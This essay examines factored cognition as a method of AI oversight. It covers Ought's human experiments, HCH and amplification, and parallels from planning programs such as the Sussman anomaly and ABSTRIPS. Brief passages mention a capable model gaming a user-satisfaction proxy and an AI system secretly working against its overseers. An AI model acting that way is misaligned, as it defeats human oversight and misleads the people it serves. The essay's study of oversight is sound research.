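# Lessons for factored cognition from automated planning and theorem proving

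## Factored cognition and what a usable split requires

Factored cognition is the proposal to solve a complex task by splitting it into many small ones, where whoever does one knows little about the others. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was using the term by 2018. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the aim as solving difficult problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture. Interest in the idea comes largely from AI safety, because humans might be able to supervise a task in small pieces when the whole is too much for them.

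Computer scientists have long asked whether hard problems can be split in this way. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a desired state, and a theorem prover looks for a proof. Researchers have built both for more than fifty years, and both run out of time on hard problems unless something splits those problems into smaller ones. This work wasn't meant to test factored cognition, but it provides a long record of successful and failed splits.

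Ought introduces factored cognition with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up facts, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations, but probably not to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics. In what Ought calls a one-step amplification, the same person gets up to 100 assistants, each a copy of that person with their own 15 minutes, but so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the second level has 10,000 workers and the third a million, yet nobody works for more than 15 minutes. The open question is what so many workers could and could not do together.

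The limiting case is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. This expands into an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Nobody can build this tree, but it defines what a person would conclude with unlimited help of this kind.

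Iterated amplification is meant to be buildable. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a human expert H and a model X that answers at random. H receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to X, reads the subanswers and writes an answer. X then trains to predict the combined system's answers. At first the subanswers are useless, so X learns only what H can answer unaided. H can then rely on X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those, and so on. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H. The splits are used to produce training data and are not kept in the finished model, which may solve the task in quite a different way.

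Christiano and colleagues' scheme depends on one assumption, that a human coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. The improvement doesn't have to be large. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

### Why an overseer would want it

Some tasks are too large for one person to do or judge. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples, and work through the choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to imitate human judgments of the designs, but those may be far from the best possible. It could learn from how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes ten years. It could also learn from a quick proxy such as user satisfaction, but a capable model may then find ways to keep users satisfied that have little to do with good transit.

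Another way is to split the comparison into usefulness, cost and risks. Cost then divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. An overseer who has no idea whether the first design is better may still be able to tell whether a construction estimate follows from the comparable projects. Ought's 2022 primer, also titled *Factored Cognition*, relates this to the difference between outcome-based AI systems, in which people supervise final results, and process-based systems, in which they supervise the steps of reasoning directly. Supervising the steps requires them to be separate and readable. Debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, also depends on the hope that a person can settle a large question by looking at small parts of it.

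All of this assumes that good parts make a good whole.

### Three conditions

A split, or decomposition, is a set of smaller tasks proposed in place of a larger one. A usable split is sufficient, meaning that solving the parts yields a solution to the whole. Its parts are also independent, so that someone can solve each without knowing how the others are solved, and each part is easier than the whole. Textbook treatments of problem solving by computer start from these conditions. The lecture notes *Basic Search Algorithms* (Stein, Lettmann and Hagen, 2021) require subproblems that a program can solve without interaction between the solution processes, and a relatively simple way to combine the results.

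Adding a long column of figures meets all three requirements. Ten people can each add a hundred figures, and the sum of their subtotals is the answer. No one needs to see anyone else's figures. If a subtotal looks wrong, a checker can redo that block without redoing the other nine. Finding the split also takes no effort, since any division of the column works.

Booking a trip is harder to divide than it looks. If one clerk finds the flight and another the hotel, both tasks depend on a shared date and budget, which neither clerk can settle alone. Suppose the traveller has £600. The first clerk finds the cheapest flight, £200 on Tuesday, and the second finds the cheapest stay, £250 from Friday. Both have done their jobs, but the dates don't match, and a stay from Tuesday costs £450, which breaks the budget. A more expensive flight on Friday, at £320, would work with the Friday stay, but the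 first clerk had no reason to pick it.

The clerks can work separately if someone decides beforehand that the traveller leaves on Friday and spends at most £330 on the flight and £270 on the hotel. But choosing the day and the limits requires knowing roughly what flights and hotels cost on each day, and finding that out was most of the problem.

A dependency is anything one part needs from another, such as a shared date or budget, a result, a definition, or a state of the world that one part changes and another relies on. A split can still work when its parts have dependencies. One test problem in Christiano and colleagues asks where item x ends up after many applications of a permutation σ, a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. To find its place after 2k shuffles, one can first ask for σᵏ(x), receive some item y, and then ask for σᵏ(y). The second question has to wait for the first, but the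 two are independent enough because only the name of one item passes between them, and whoever answers the second doesn't need to know how y was found. The trip is harder to split because the clerks need to influence each other's choices.

The third condition, that the parts be easier than the original problem, is easy to overlook. The split "Find the first step of the solution, then find the rest" is sufficient, but it may leave both parts about as hard as the original. Amplification can sometimes work without meeting this condition. Another of the test problems is to find the shortest route through a network. To find the first stop, the splitting rule sends X the same question, compares the reply with an alternative, which is sometimes a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems closer. This doesn't make the question easier, but it slightly improves a poor answer, and repeated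 training builds on the improvement. A person who wants to solve a problem today, or check a solution, has no such training loop and so needs easier parts.

### Goals, lemmas and AND-OR graphs

Planning and theorem proving both use the terms "goal" and "subgoal". A goal is what the program has to achieve or prove, which is a state of the world in planning and a statement in theorem proving. Splitting a goal replaces it with smaller goals, called subgoals.

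Mathematicians usually split a proof using lemmas, which are intermediate statements proved separately and then used to prove something else. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, then by the lemma some prime divides the result. That prime can't be on the list, because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1. A reader can check the lemma without knowing the theorem, and can take the lemma on trust when checking the rest of the proof.

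A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. It can also check that a theorem follows from certain lemmas before anyone has proved the lemmas. So in formal mathematics, a machine can confirm the first condition, sufficiency, in advance. There is no such check for the transit comparison. If the list of considerations leaves out an important one, an overseer can approve every part and still end up with the worse design.

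The standard representation of problem splitting is the AND-OR graph. *Problem Reduction Representations*, a page of lecture notes from the University of Texas, describes how a program produces one. The program reduces a problem to simpler subproblems whose solution would solve the original, then does the same to each subproblem until it reaches ones it can solve immediately. A goal may have several alternative splits, only one of which needs to be solved, but every part of that split is necessary. *Solution to an AND/OR Graph*, from the same notes, therefore counts an OR node as solved when at least one of its successors is solved, and an AND node only when all of them are.

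Attending a meeting in Lisbon, for instance, might be an OR node with two successors, joining by video and going in person. Going in person is an AND node, with a flight and a hotel below it. By the rules just given, a Tuesday flight solves one part, a Friday hotel booking solves the other, and the whole trip counts as solved even though the dates don't match. The plain graph treats the parts as independent and has no place to record that the two bookings must agree. A program that uses it on a problem with shared dates or a shared budget needs an additional mechanism to detect conflicts.

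### What a good split saves

Splitting a problem is attractive mostly because it can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to search. Suppose a solution takes 12 steps, with 10 choices at each, so there are 10¹² possible sequences. If someone supplies the points the solution reaches after the fourth and eighth steps, three separate problems of 4 steps remain. Each has 10⁴ sequences, for a total of 3 × 10⁴, which is about 33 million times fewer. In general, with b choices per step and n steps, cutting the problem into k equal parts replaces bⁿ sequences with k × bⁿᐟᵏ, because the sizes of the separate searches add instead of multiplying.

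The reduction is large enough to allow for many bad guesses. If a program tried a million wrong pairs of intermediate points before finding the right one, and ran the full 3 × 10⁴ trials on each, it would still need about 33 times fewer trials than a search without a split. But the guesses have to be better than random. There are 10⁸ ways to play the first eight steps, and each might lead through a different pair of points. Testing all those pairs from scratch would take 3 × 10¹² trials, three times as many as searching without a split. The calculation for the good case assumes that the intermediate points are already known, and finding them may be much of the difficulty.

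It also assumes that the parts don't interact. If the way a program completes the first four steps uses up money or moves something that a later step needs, one solution to each part is no longer enough. The program has to try combinations of solutions, as many as 10¹² in the worst case.

### Who finds the split, and at what cost

Besides the three conditions, it matters who finds the split and how much work that takes. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the researchers found the splits beforehand. They tested five algorithmic problems and, in place of a human, used a program they had written to split each one correctly. X, the model being trained, learned nearly as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per problem, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of labelled examples. This is good evidence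 that a model can learn from a split once somebody has one, but the researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

For those tasks, it argues by analogy with organisations. Teams of people often outperform individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people because they can work one after another and have no careers or conflicting interests to protect. The collaboration can also be wasteful, as long as it helps at all.

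Sceptics doubt that conflicting interests are the main trouble with organisations. Colleagues who want the same thing still spend much of their day explaining things to each other, because the best fix for a problem in one person's part often lies in someone else's. A worker in a factored system answers the question and leaves, so they can't speak up an hour later when their knowledge turns out to matter. This seems the stronger point, because making all the workers identical and well-meaning doesn't remove the dependencies between their tasks. Efficiency also matters to anyone who plans to run the split directly and not just train on it. Christiano and colleagues grant that solving pieces independently can be much less efficient than treating a problem as a whole, and Ought reported that reading questions which take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split into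 pieces.

It is not obvious what should count as a piece of a problem. Someone who thinks about a chess position for an hour makes progress on it, while someone who works out whether a particular bishop move is good solves a subproblem, yet both have learned something new. One proposed way to distinguish them is by the length of what they must report back to the main problem. The hour of thought leaves half-formed ideas that no short message could convey, while the verdict on the bishop move may be three words long. By this measure, a good split hides complexity. Three teams can each write a third of a large program if each needs only a brief description of how its part connects to the others, and a hotel clerk can book a room given only a date and a spending limit. The measure also explains why an instruction like "make some more progress" doesn't work for a worker who remembers nothing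 and can return only a short answer.

Length is only a rough guide, though. If two people each produce a very long string of digits and a third compares them position by position, the split is still good, because the comparison is simple however long the strings are. Total work is probably the better measure. It includes stating the parts, solving them and combining the answers, plus any work the parts needlessly repeat. It also includes finding the split, which people often can't do until they have thought about the subject for a long time.

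## Ought's experiments with people who saw only part of a task

In 2018 and 2019, Ought ran experiments to find out how much people can do when each sees only part of a task. The participants, volunteers at first and later paid contractors, worked on reading questions, programming puzzles and claims about reviews. They stood in for the AI systems that Ought hoped would eventually do this work.

### Question trees in Mosaic

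Mosaic was a web app for answering questions recursively. A participant opened a workspace containing one question and either answered it or wrote subquestions, which went to other people in their own workspaces. As of July 2018, Ought's staff had tried the app only informally, with one person doing every part (Ought, 2018). One person remembers the other workspaces, so these trials did not test the main difficulty, which is answering a question without seeing the rest of the task.

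In sessions with several people, someone had to decide who should work on which question next. The staff had planned to give this job to a human manager, but it was harder than they expected. They instead wrote a program that kept people from sharing a workspace and scheduled subquestions before the questions that depended on them.

In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from AI research organisations such as OpenAI. In all but one session, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. They solved only a few, because dividing the work made each question take at least an hour or two. Ought's staff thought the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly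 hard".

The ninety-second time limit caused some of the trouble by making people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much each person could read and write, to perhaps 400 characters. Limiting length also seems closer to the original idea, which restricts what workers know about the rest of the task but doesn't require them to hurry. Ought also introduced "oracles", people with full background information and unlimited time, who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. Oracles kept the trees small enough to finish. But a tree that relies on oracles doesn't show that a split works unless someone could have split the oracles' questions too.

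### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

Over the same months Ben Goldhaber ran a different experiment for Ought, called Relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. The first player had ten minutes to read the problem, write notes in a shared document and start on the code. A new player then took over the notes and code, and the handoffs continued until someone found the right answer. Nobody had to split the problem, but reading it could take most of a turn, so players often depended on earlier ones to leave them a manageable job.

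About 100 programmers signed up. They made 281 attempts at 40 problems, which came to about 47 hours of work, and solved four.

This result is hard to interpret, though critics have treated it as a plain failure. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. Players spent 47 hours on 40 problems, an average of about 70 minutes each, but 15 of the problems had fewer than five turns and so got at most 40 minutes. Many chains therefore stopped at a point when someone working alone might not have finished either. Ought had no matched group of people working alone, and some of the players couldn't have solved these problems by themselves. Relay was probably less efficient than ordinary work, at least for inexperienced players, but the experiment can't show by how much.

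The handovers are more informative. One player sometimes received a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for, but finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code. The longest chain had 41 players and ended without a solution, probably in part because none of them had found a one-line error.

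In a bleaker second-hand account from another player, people kept repeating each other's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If that is right, the relay sometimes succeeded because it reached a fast programmer, and splitting the work didn't help. In other chains, players did build on earlier work. They solved one problem in three turns and came within 0.00000001 of the answer to another after 13.

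With practice, players learned to use part of their turn to prepare the next one. They restated the problem more simply, wrote tests for individual pieces and marked which tasks were ready to start. Goldhaber concluded that whoever splits a task should first decide what each part will return.

### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting the work of answering a question to splitting the work of judging an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Breaking any interesting question into small pieces produced an enormous tree of subquestions. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is little point in reproducing them piece by piece. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Finally, judgments are more useful than demonstrations for training an AI system that can't copy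 people exactly, because they show which of two imperfect attempts is better.

The new experiments were a game in which a judge had to decide what the author of an album review thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to get a wrong but plausible answer accepted. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a different judge, under the same limits, decided which answer to believe. Eventually a judge had to decide without asking any more questions. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

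By October more than 60 people were working a combined 150-plus hours a week, and Ought still hadn't shown that the method worked reliably. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies participants found suited only this game and these reviews. Skilled participants also made mistakes, and one mistake could let the dishonest expert win, so Ought began giving the same question to several people and letting them vote.

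The trees were still too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and produced no answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. This saves a great deal of work, but it protects the judge only if the honest expert can tell which branch contains the error.

### One step of an argument about a film

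In the last experiment in the series, Ought replaced the open-ended questioning with short arguments written in advance. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought (2020), describes the procedure. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same employee then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false, from a few subclaims and quotations supporting each one. Another employee added quotations that undermined the argument's steps.

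Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which averaged about four steps, the most favourable scoring rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. So people who saw a single step could catch many bad arguments, but the method rejected more than half of the good ones.

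However, the researchers chose that scoring rule after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on it. Under that rule, a step failed if roughly the lowest of its judgments was below 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, with a threshold of 50% and less weight on the lowest judgment, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, even in arguments this short, and they tended to believe both true and false claims.

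In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. Together they look convincing, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. This is a failure of sufficiency, because the subclaims can all be true without establishing the claim. The employee arguing against the claim couldn't explain this because the rules allowed only quotations, and there was no passage to quote that would identify the missing evidence.

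Judges also went wrong when they needed the rest of the review to interpret a quotation. Quotations calling the activists in one film "kids" and "brats" supported the false claim that they were in high school. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, which was clear from several remarks scattered through the review but not from any short quotation. Similarly, six of the twelve true claims that judges rejected had evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous for a small argument. For example, a review can make a film sound good over two paragraphs without stating it in any one sentence.

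These results don't show whether further splitting helps, which is their most important gap for factored cognition. Arguments with subclaims did only slightly better than arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim, and the difference was too small to mean much. Ought hoped that five-level arguments would eventually work for entire collections of books. If each claim has three subclaims, a five-level argument has 121 steps. Even if judges wrongly rejected only 1% of sound steps, with independent errors, only about 30% of sound arguments would pass. Larger arguments therefore need either far more reliable judges or a rule that tolerates some errors.

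Ought listed other limitations. The employees picked claims that suited this kind of argument, and some participants judged more than one step of the same argument, although Ought dropped judgments that participants reported as affected. No group of judges saw the whole argument, so it is hard to tell how many errors came from isolating the steps and how many came from judging a film review by a few short quotations.

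### The objection from ordinary firms

One critic argued in 2022 that anyone with experience of a company could have predicted all this. The critic granted that some problems split well, as in assembly lines and in competitive markets where separate firms each make one part of a product. But overseeing AI by factored cognition means splitting nearly any problem that comes up, then splitting its parts, and so on. A single part that nobody can split without missing something crucial is enough to ruin the result.

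In the critic's view, companies run into such parts all the time. A product designer who can also program tends to get much better results than a designer working with a programmer, and firms haven't found a general way to close the gap despite strong incentives to do so. A group of 100 people gets more done in a month than one person because it puts in 100 times the hours, but this doesn't answer the objection unless the group can do it without anyone taking on a large piece. The critic was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world.

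The claim about a single unsplittable part is too strong. Such a part does no harm if one worker can do all of it, and another split may avoid it. But a scheme that has to handle every problem will probably run into some parts that are both unsplittable and too large for one worker. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related problem that some parts may be small but still hard to judge. For example, someone assessing an AI system may have to decide how relevant one experiment is to whether the system is secretly working against its overseers. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. The paper still defends splitting as useful so long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the original question.

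The main reply to the critic was that firms are a poor guide to HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Economic theories of why firms and markets waste effort nearly always assume that people have different interests, and most of the waste disappears from the models without that assumption. The workers in HCH have no conflicting interests, and there is no limit to how many of them can help.

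The critic answered that even people with a common goal struggle with credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result better or worse. Startups of about 20 people have this problem, although few people in them are selfish. Prices can help even people who trust each other completely, because they can learn from a price what an action costs someone else, without a long explanation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, members of one shared household spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do, until they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the others a fixed amount for it. Everyone had been honest from the start, but the agreement still ended most of the negotiation.

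HCH might also spread persuasive errors, even if every worker meant well. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and sends back a message arguing that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the next worker up finds it convincing, they pass it on, whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and those that reached the top would be the most persuasive.

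The person who had rejected the comparison with firms was also sceptical of HCH, but replied that we can't tell from real organisations how bad credit assignment would be without self-interest, because their members nearly always have some reason to claim more credit than they deserve. That is a fair point about the size of the problem, but small teams with a common purpose are the closest evidence available, and they do have coordination problems. The Relay players also had little to gain from misleading each other, yet some spent entire turns catching up.

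Ought's chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, thought that trading real-world examples for and against splitting could become "an endless and uninteresting game", and that it seemed more useful to ask how researchers should update on new results. The critic countered that everyday examples provide far more evidence than experiments, at far lower cost, and that an endless supply of failures would itself be enough reason to reject the approach. But nobody in the exchange had counted cases, and a collection of memorable failures doesn't show what share of problems people can split. Few companies, moreover, design their work so that employees know as little as possible about the rest of it.

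### What small experiments can show

Ought's experiments were much smaller than the systems they were supposed to inform. Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, acknowledged that the early ones were small and used people who already knew the research background. Amplification with two subquestions per step, run for 100 rounds, approximates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Twenty-two people failed to finish a tree in two months, which is weak evidence about what such a system could do, but no reason to expect it to succeed.

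Short turns make the results even harder to interpret, because every new worker has to read before doing anything useful. Suppose a task needs an hour of useful work and each newcomer spends 8 minutes catching up. Ten-minute turns leave 2 useful minutes each, so the task takes 30 turns, or five hours. Half-hour turns leave 22 useful minutes each, so the task takes three turns, or at most an hour and a half, even though the problem and the workers' skills are the same. We therefore can't tell from a relay with a single turn length whether a task is hard to split or the turns are too short.

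In Ought's *AMA*, a public question session in August 2022, staff recalled that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether a simpler task would have worked or the method was at fault. The experiments are more useful as evidence of two specific problems. Handing over unfinished work took a lot of effort, and judges missed gaps that were hard to see from one step. Both findings would be more convincing if the same people had also done the tasks alone or judged complete arguments.

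### After 2019

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts and later helped researchers search and read academic papers. Elicit kept some of the original idea of splitting a question into smaller ones. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, a system can check separately whether the participants and the researchers knew who was receiving the treatment. These questions can be split further, down to whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company, that most of the staff had moved there and that Ought itself would do very little for the next few years.

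The most similar work with people comes from software engineering. *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019) describes a study in which nine people built a small web service through 350 microtasks. A worker picked one thing a function should do, wrote a test for it and then wrote the code. The finished service worked but had four defects. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) adds that the median microtask took under five minutes and the workers correctly implemented 27 of the 34 intended behaviours.

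These workers did much better than the Relay players despite having even less time per task, probably because they didn't have to decide how to divide the work. The system automatically generated microtasks that each concerned a single function, and tests could catch many mistakes before the next worker arrived. The work was still slow, even though the program was simple. In 21 hours the nine participants wrote 216 lines of code and 397 lines of tests.

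More recent studies of human oversight have mostly given one judge a whole exchange. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about Covid-19 from the arguments of AI systems. Like Ought's judges, they couldn't read the underlying sources, but they saw more than one step. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that gave human judges extra help, with opposing arguments in one and guidance on what to research in the other. In neither study did the help give an overall advantage over consulting an AI model.

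Theoretical work now also addresses unreliable judges, a problem Ought encountered. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Nobody seems to have repeated Ought's recursive experiments with people on a larger scale, and researchers who study isolated steps now mostly give them to language models.

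## Interfering subgoals and abstract plans in early planning programs

It is hard to tell how much of the trouble in Ought's experiments came from splitting the work and how much from the people doing it. Planning programs remove most of that doubt because they follow their rules exactly and don't lose stored information. Some early programs still went wrong on a puzzle with three toy blocks because of how they split it.

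### How a planner represents a problem

The standard representation of planning problems comes from STRIPS, a program that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote around 1970 to plan for a mobile robot called Shakey. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same.

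In the blocks world, a robot arm moves one block at a time, and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. Moving block A from the table onto block B requires both A and B to have clear tops. Afterwards, A is on B, and the top of B is no longer clear.

A planner achieves a fact by picking an action that makes it true and treating any unmet precondition of that action as a new subgoal. Most goals consist of several facts, and the obvious way to split such a goal is to achieve the facts one at a time.

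### Three blocks and two subgoals

Suppose block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Achieving "A on B" alone takes two moves, and achieving "B on C" alone takes one.

A planner that begins with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B. To move B onto C, it must take A off again. It then puts B on C and A back on B, for a total of five moves.

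Beginning with "B on C" is worse. The planner achieves this in one move, but that leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. To get A onto B, it takes B off C, which undoes the first subgoal, then moves C to the table and puts A on B. To restore "B on C", it takes A off B, puts B on C and puts A back on B, for a total of seven moves.

The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first move clears A, which is a step toward "A on B", but the second achieves "B on C" before the third achieves "A on B". A program that completes one subgoal before starting the other can't find this plan, whichever it starts with and however good it is at each subgoal separately. Planning researchers call the puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his 1973 MIT thesis.

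This split fails only one of the three conditions for a usable split, which is independence. Each subgoal is easier than the whole problem, and any state in which both hold satisfies the goal. The same waste occurs outside toy block problems. Knoblock (1994) describes general-purpose planners that spend time solving one aspect of a problem and then have to discard the solution while they solve another.

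### Keeping a record of what depends on what

Partial-order planners, which appeared in the mid-1970s, avoid the anomaly by leaving actions unordered until there is a reason to order them. To detect such reasons, many of them use causal links to record why each action is in the plan. A causal link names a fact, the action that supplies it and the action that needs it, and the fact must stay true between the two actions.

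On the three blocks, such a planner starts by adding "put A on B" and "put B on C", one for each subgoal, without ordering them. Putting A on B requires A to be clear, so the planner adds "move C to the table" and links it to "put A on B". C therefore has to move before A.

Putting B on C requires B to be clear. This is already true at the start, so the planner links the initial state to "put B on C". The link protects this condition, which "put A on B" would destroy by covering B, so "put A on B" must come after "put B on C". Moving C to the table requires C to be clear, and "put B on C" would cover it, so C has to move before B does. The only order left is the three-move plan.

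Each of these conflicts had a single solution, because nothing can come before the initial state. In general, an action that threatens a link can go either before the action that supplies the fact or after the one that needs it. Twenty threats therefore allow up to 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, many of which lead to contradictions later. The planner also has to check each new action against every existing link, and each new link against every action. A plan with 50 actions and 100 links has 5,000 pairs to check. Finding an action that achieves a given subgoal is often easy by comparison, so most of the work goes into managing dependencies.

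Whether leaving the order open saves time depends on the search strategy and the structure of the problem. More importantly for factored cognition, some person or program has to see the links across the whole plan, because a worker whose only job is "put A on B" can't tell that the job has to wait. This coordinator needs to know only what each part requires, supplies and destroys, which may be much less than everything involved in doing it. Splitting the work therefore still has some benefit, provided that each worker can list these completely.

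### Independent, serialisable and non-serialisable subgoals

Some subgoals interfere less than these two. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Richard Korf distinguished three classes of subgoals by what happens when a planner works on them one at a time.

Subgoals are independent if every action affects progress towards only one of them. For example, placing a piece in one jigsaw puzzle never changes another puzzle. A planner can search for a solution to each independent subgoal separately, and the total size of these searches is the sum of their sizes. Each search also has fewer choices at each step. If two puzzles have five available moves each, the search for a solution to one can ignore the five moves in the other.

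Subgoals are serialisable if the planner can achieve them in some order without undoing an earlier one. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. If the planner gets the largest disk to its final peg first, then the next largest, and so on, it never has to move a finished disk again, because smaller disks can always sit on top of it. Starting with the smallest disk doesn't work, because it has to move off the final peg before any larger disk can go there.

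For serialisable subgoals, the total search effort is still the sum of the separate searches, but finding the right order may itself be hard. Ten subgoals have 3,628,800 possible orders. Protecting finished subgoals can also make the plan longer than necessary, because later actions have to work around them.

Subgoals are non-serialisable when no order of achieving them avoids undoing earlier ones. The usual example is Rubik's Cube, where each subgoal is to put one small cube in its correct place. A quarter turn of one face moves eight of the 20 small cubes that can change places, so eventually every useful turn disturbs some that are already in position. The number of small cubes in place is then a poor measure of progress, because a state with more of them in place may be no closer to the solution. A planner that never undoes a subgoal gets stuck, but if it can undo them freely, it has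 to search the whole problem as it would without subgoals.

Korf (1982), in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube*, got around this with macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that a program treats as a single action. A macro-operator may temporarily disturb finished pieces, but it ends with them restored and one more piece in place. The program searches for these sequences in advance and stores them in a table indexed by the next piece to place and its current position. It can then solve a scrambled cube by looking up one sequence after another. Its strategies needed as few moves as those people used, or fewer. *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators* applies the method to other puzzles, including the Fifteen Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a square tray.

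Macro-operators make the subgoals serialisable, but each sequence has to restore all the finished pieces together, so the program can't find it by looking at one piece alone. The program does this work once and then reuses the sequences on every scrambled cube. Someone with a single unfamiliar problem would have to do all the work for one solution.

The choice of subgoals also matters. The planner can solve the three-block problem without undoing any steps if it adds "C on the table" as a subgoal and builds the tower from the bottom up. It moves C to the table, puts B on C, and then puts A on B. The original two subgoals only restate the goal, while the added one reflects the fact that the bottom block of a tower has to rest on the table.

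Whether subgoals interfere also depends on the planner. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a set of lecture slides, calls two subgoals trivially serialisable for a planner if the planner can extend every plan it makes for either subgoal into a plan for both. The subgoals "A on B" and "B on C" fail this test for a planner that fixes a complete sequence of moves for "A on B" and can add moves only at the end. A planner that can still insert actions between others can fit "put B on C" into its plan. Such loosely ordered plans take more work to manage, so the slides recommend the planner that commits most firmly while most problems remain trivially serialisable for it.

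Later work suggests that achieving a single fact was rarely the hard part. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (2012), Lipovetzky and Geffner showed that many standard test domains are provably easy if the goal is a single fact. Their search discards any state that doesn't contain a new combination of facts, up to a small fixed size. With a limit of two, for example, the search keeps no more states than there are single facts and pairs of facts. The goals in the actual test problems usually combine several facts, so the program also has to break them into a series of subgoals. This is encouraging evidence that the parts are easy, but the test problems are artificial, and a domain made of simple facts and actions is a favourable case.

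### Planning the important parts first

Another way to split a problem is by importance. A person planning a holiday abroad usually settles the flights before the bus to the airport. ABSTRIPS, which Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974, applies this idea to STRIPS-style planning. It ranks the preconditions and first makes a plan using only the highest-ranked ones. It then adds the actions needed to satisfy the next rank, and continues until the plan satisfies every precondition.

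Suppose a robot in a corridor has to fetch a box from a storeroom. It can enter the storeroom only if a doorway connects the two rooms and the door is open. No action can create a doorway, so that precondition gets a high rank. The robot can usually open a door, so the open door is treated as a detail. The first plan might be to enter by the west door, go to the box and push it back the same way. At the next level, the planner inserts "open the west door" before the first step.

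The more abstract plan provides a sequence of intermediate goals, and getting from each one to the next is a smaller planning problem. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that under suitable assumptions this can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. This reduction requires the number of levels to grow with the size of the problem. In the Towers of Hanoi each disk can have its own level, but the blocks world has no obvious way to divide problems into levels like this.

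ABSTRIPS decides whether a precondition is a detail partly by testing whether a short plan could achieve it. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* points out that this implicitly treats the details as independent, and that the method can slow a planner down when they are not. For instance, the robot's battery might have enough charge to force open either of two stiff doors but not both. Each door is a detail when considered alone, but a plan that uses both fails. This is the same problem as with the traveller's budget.

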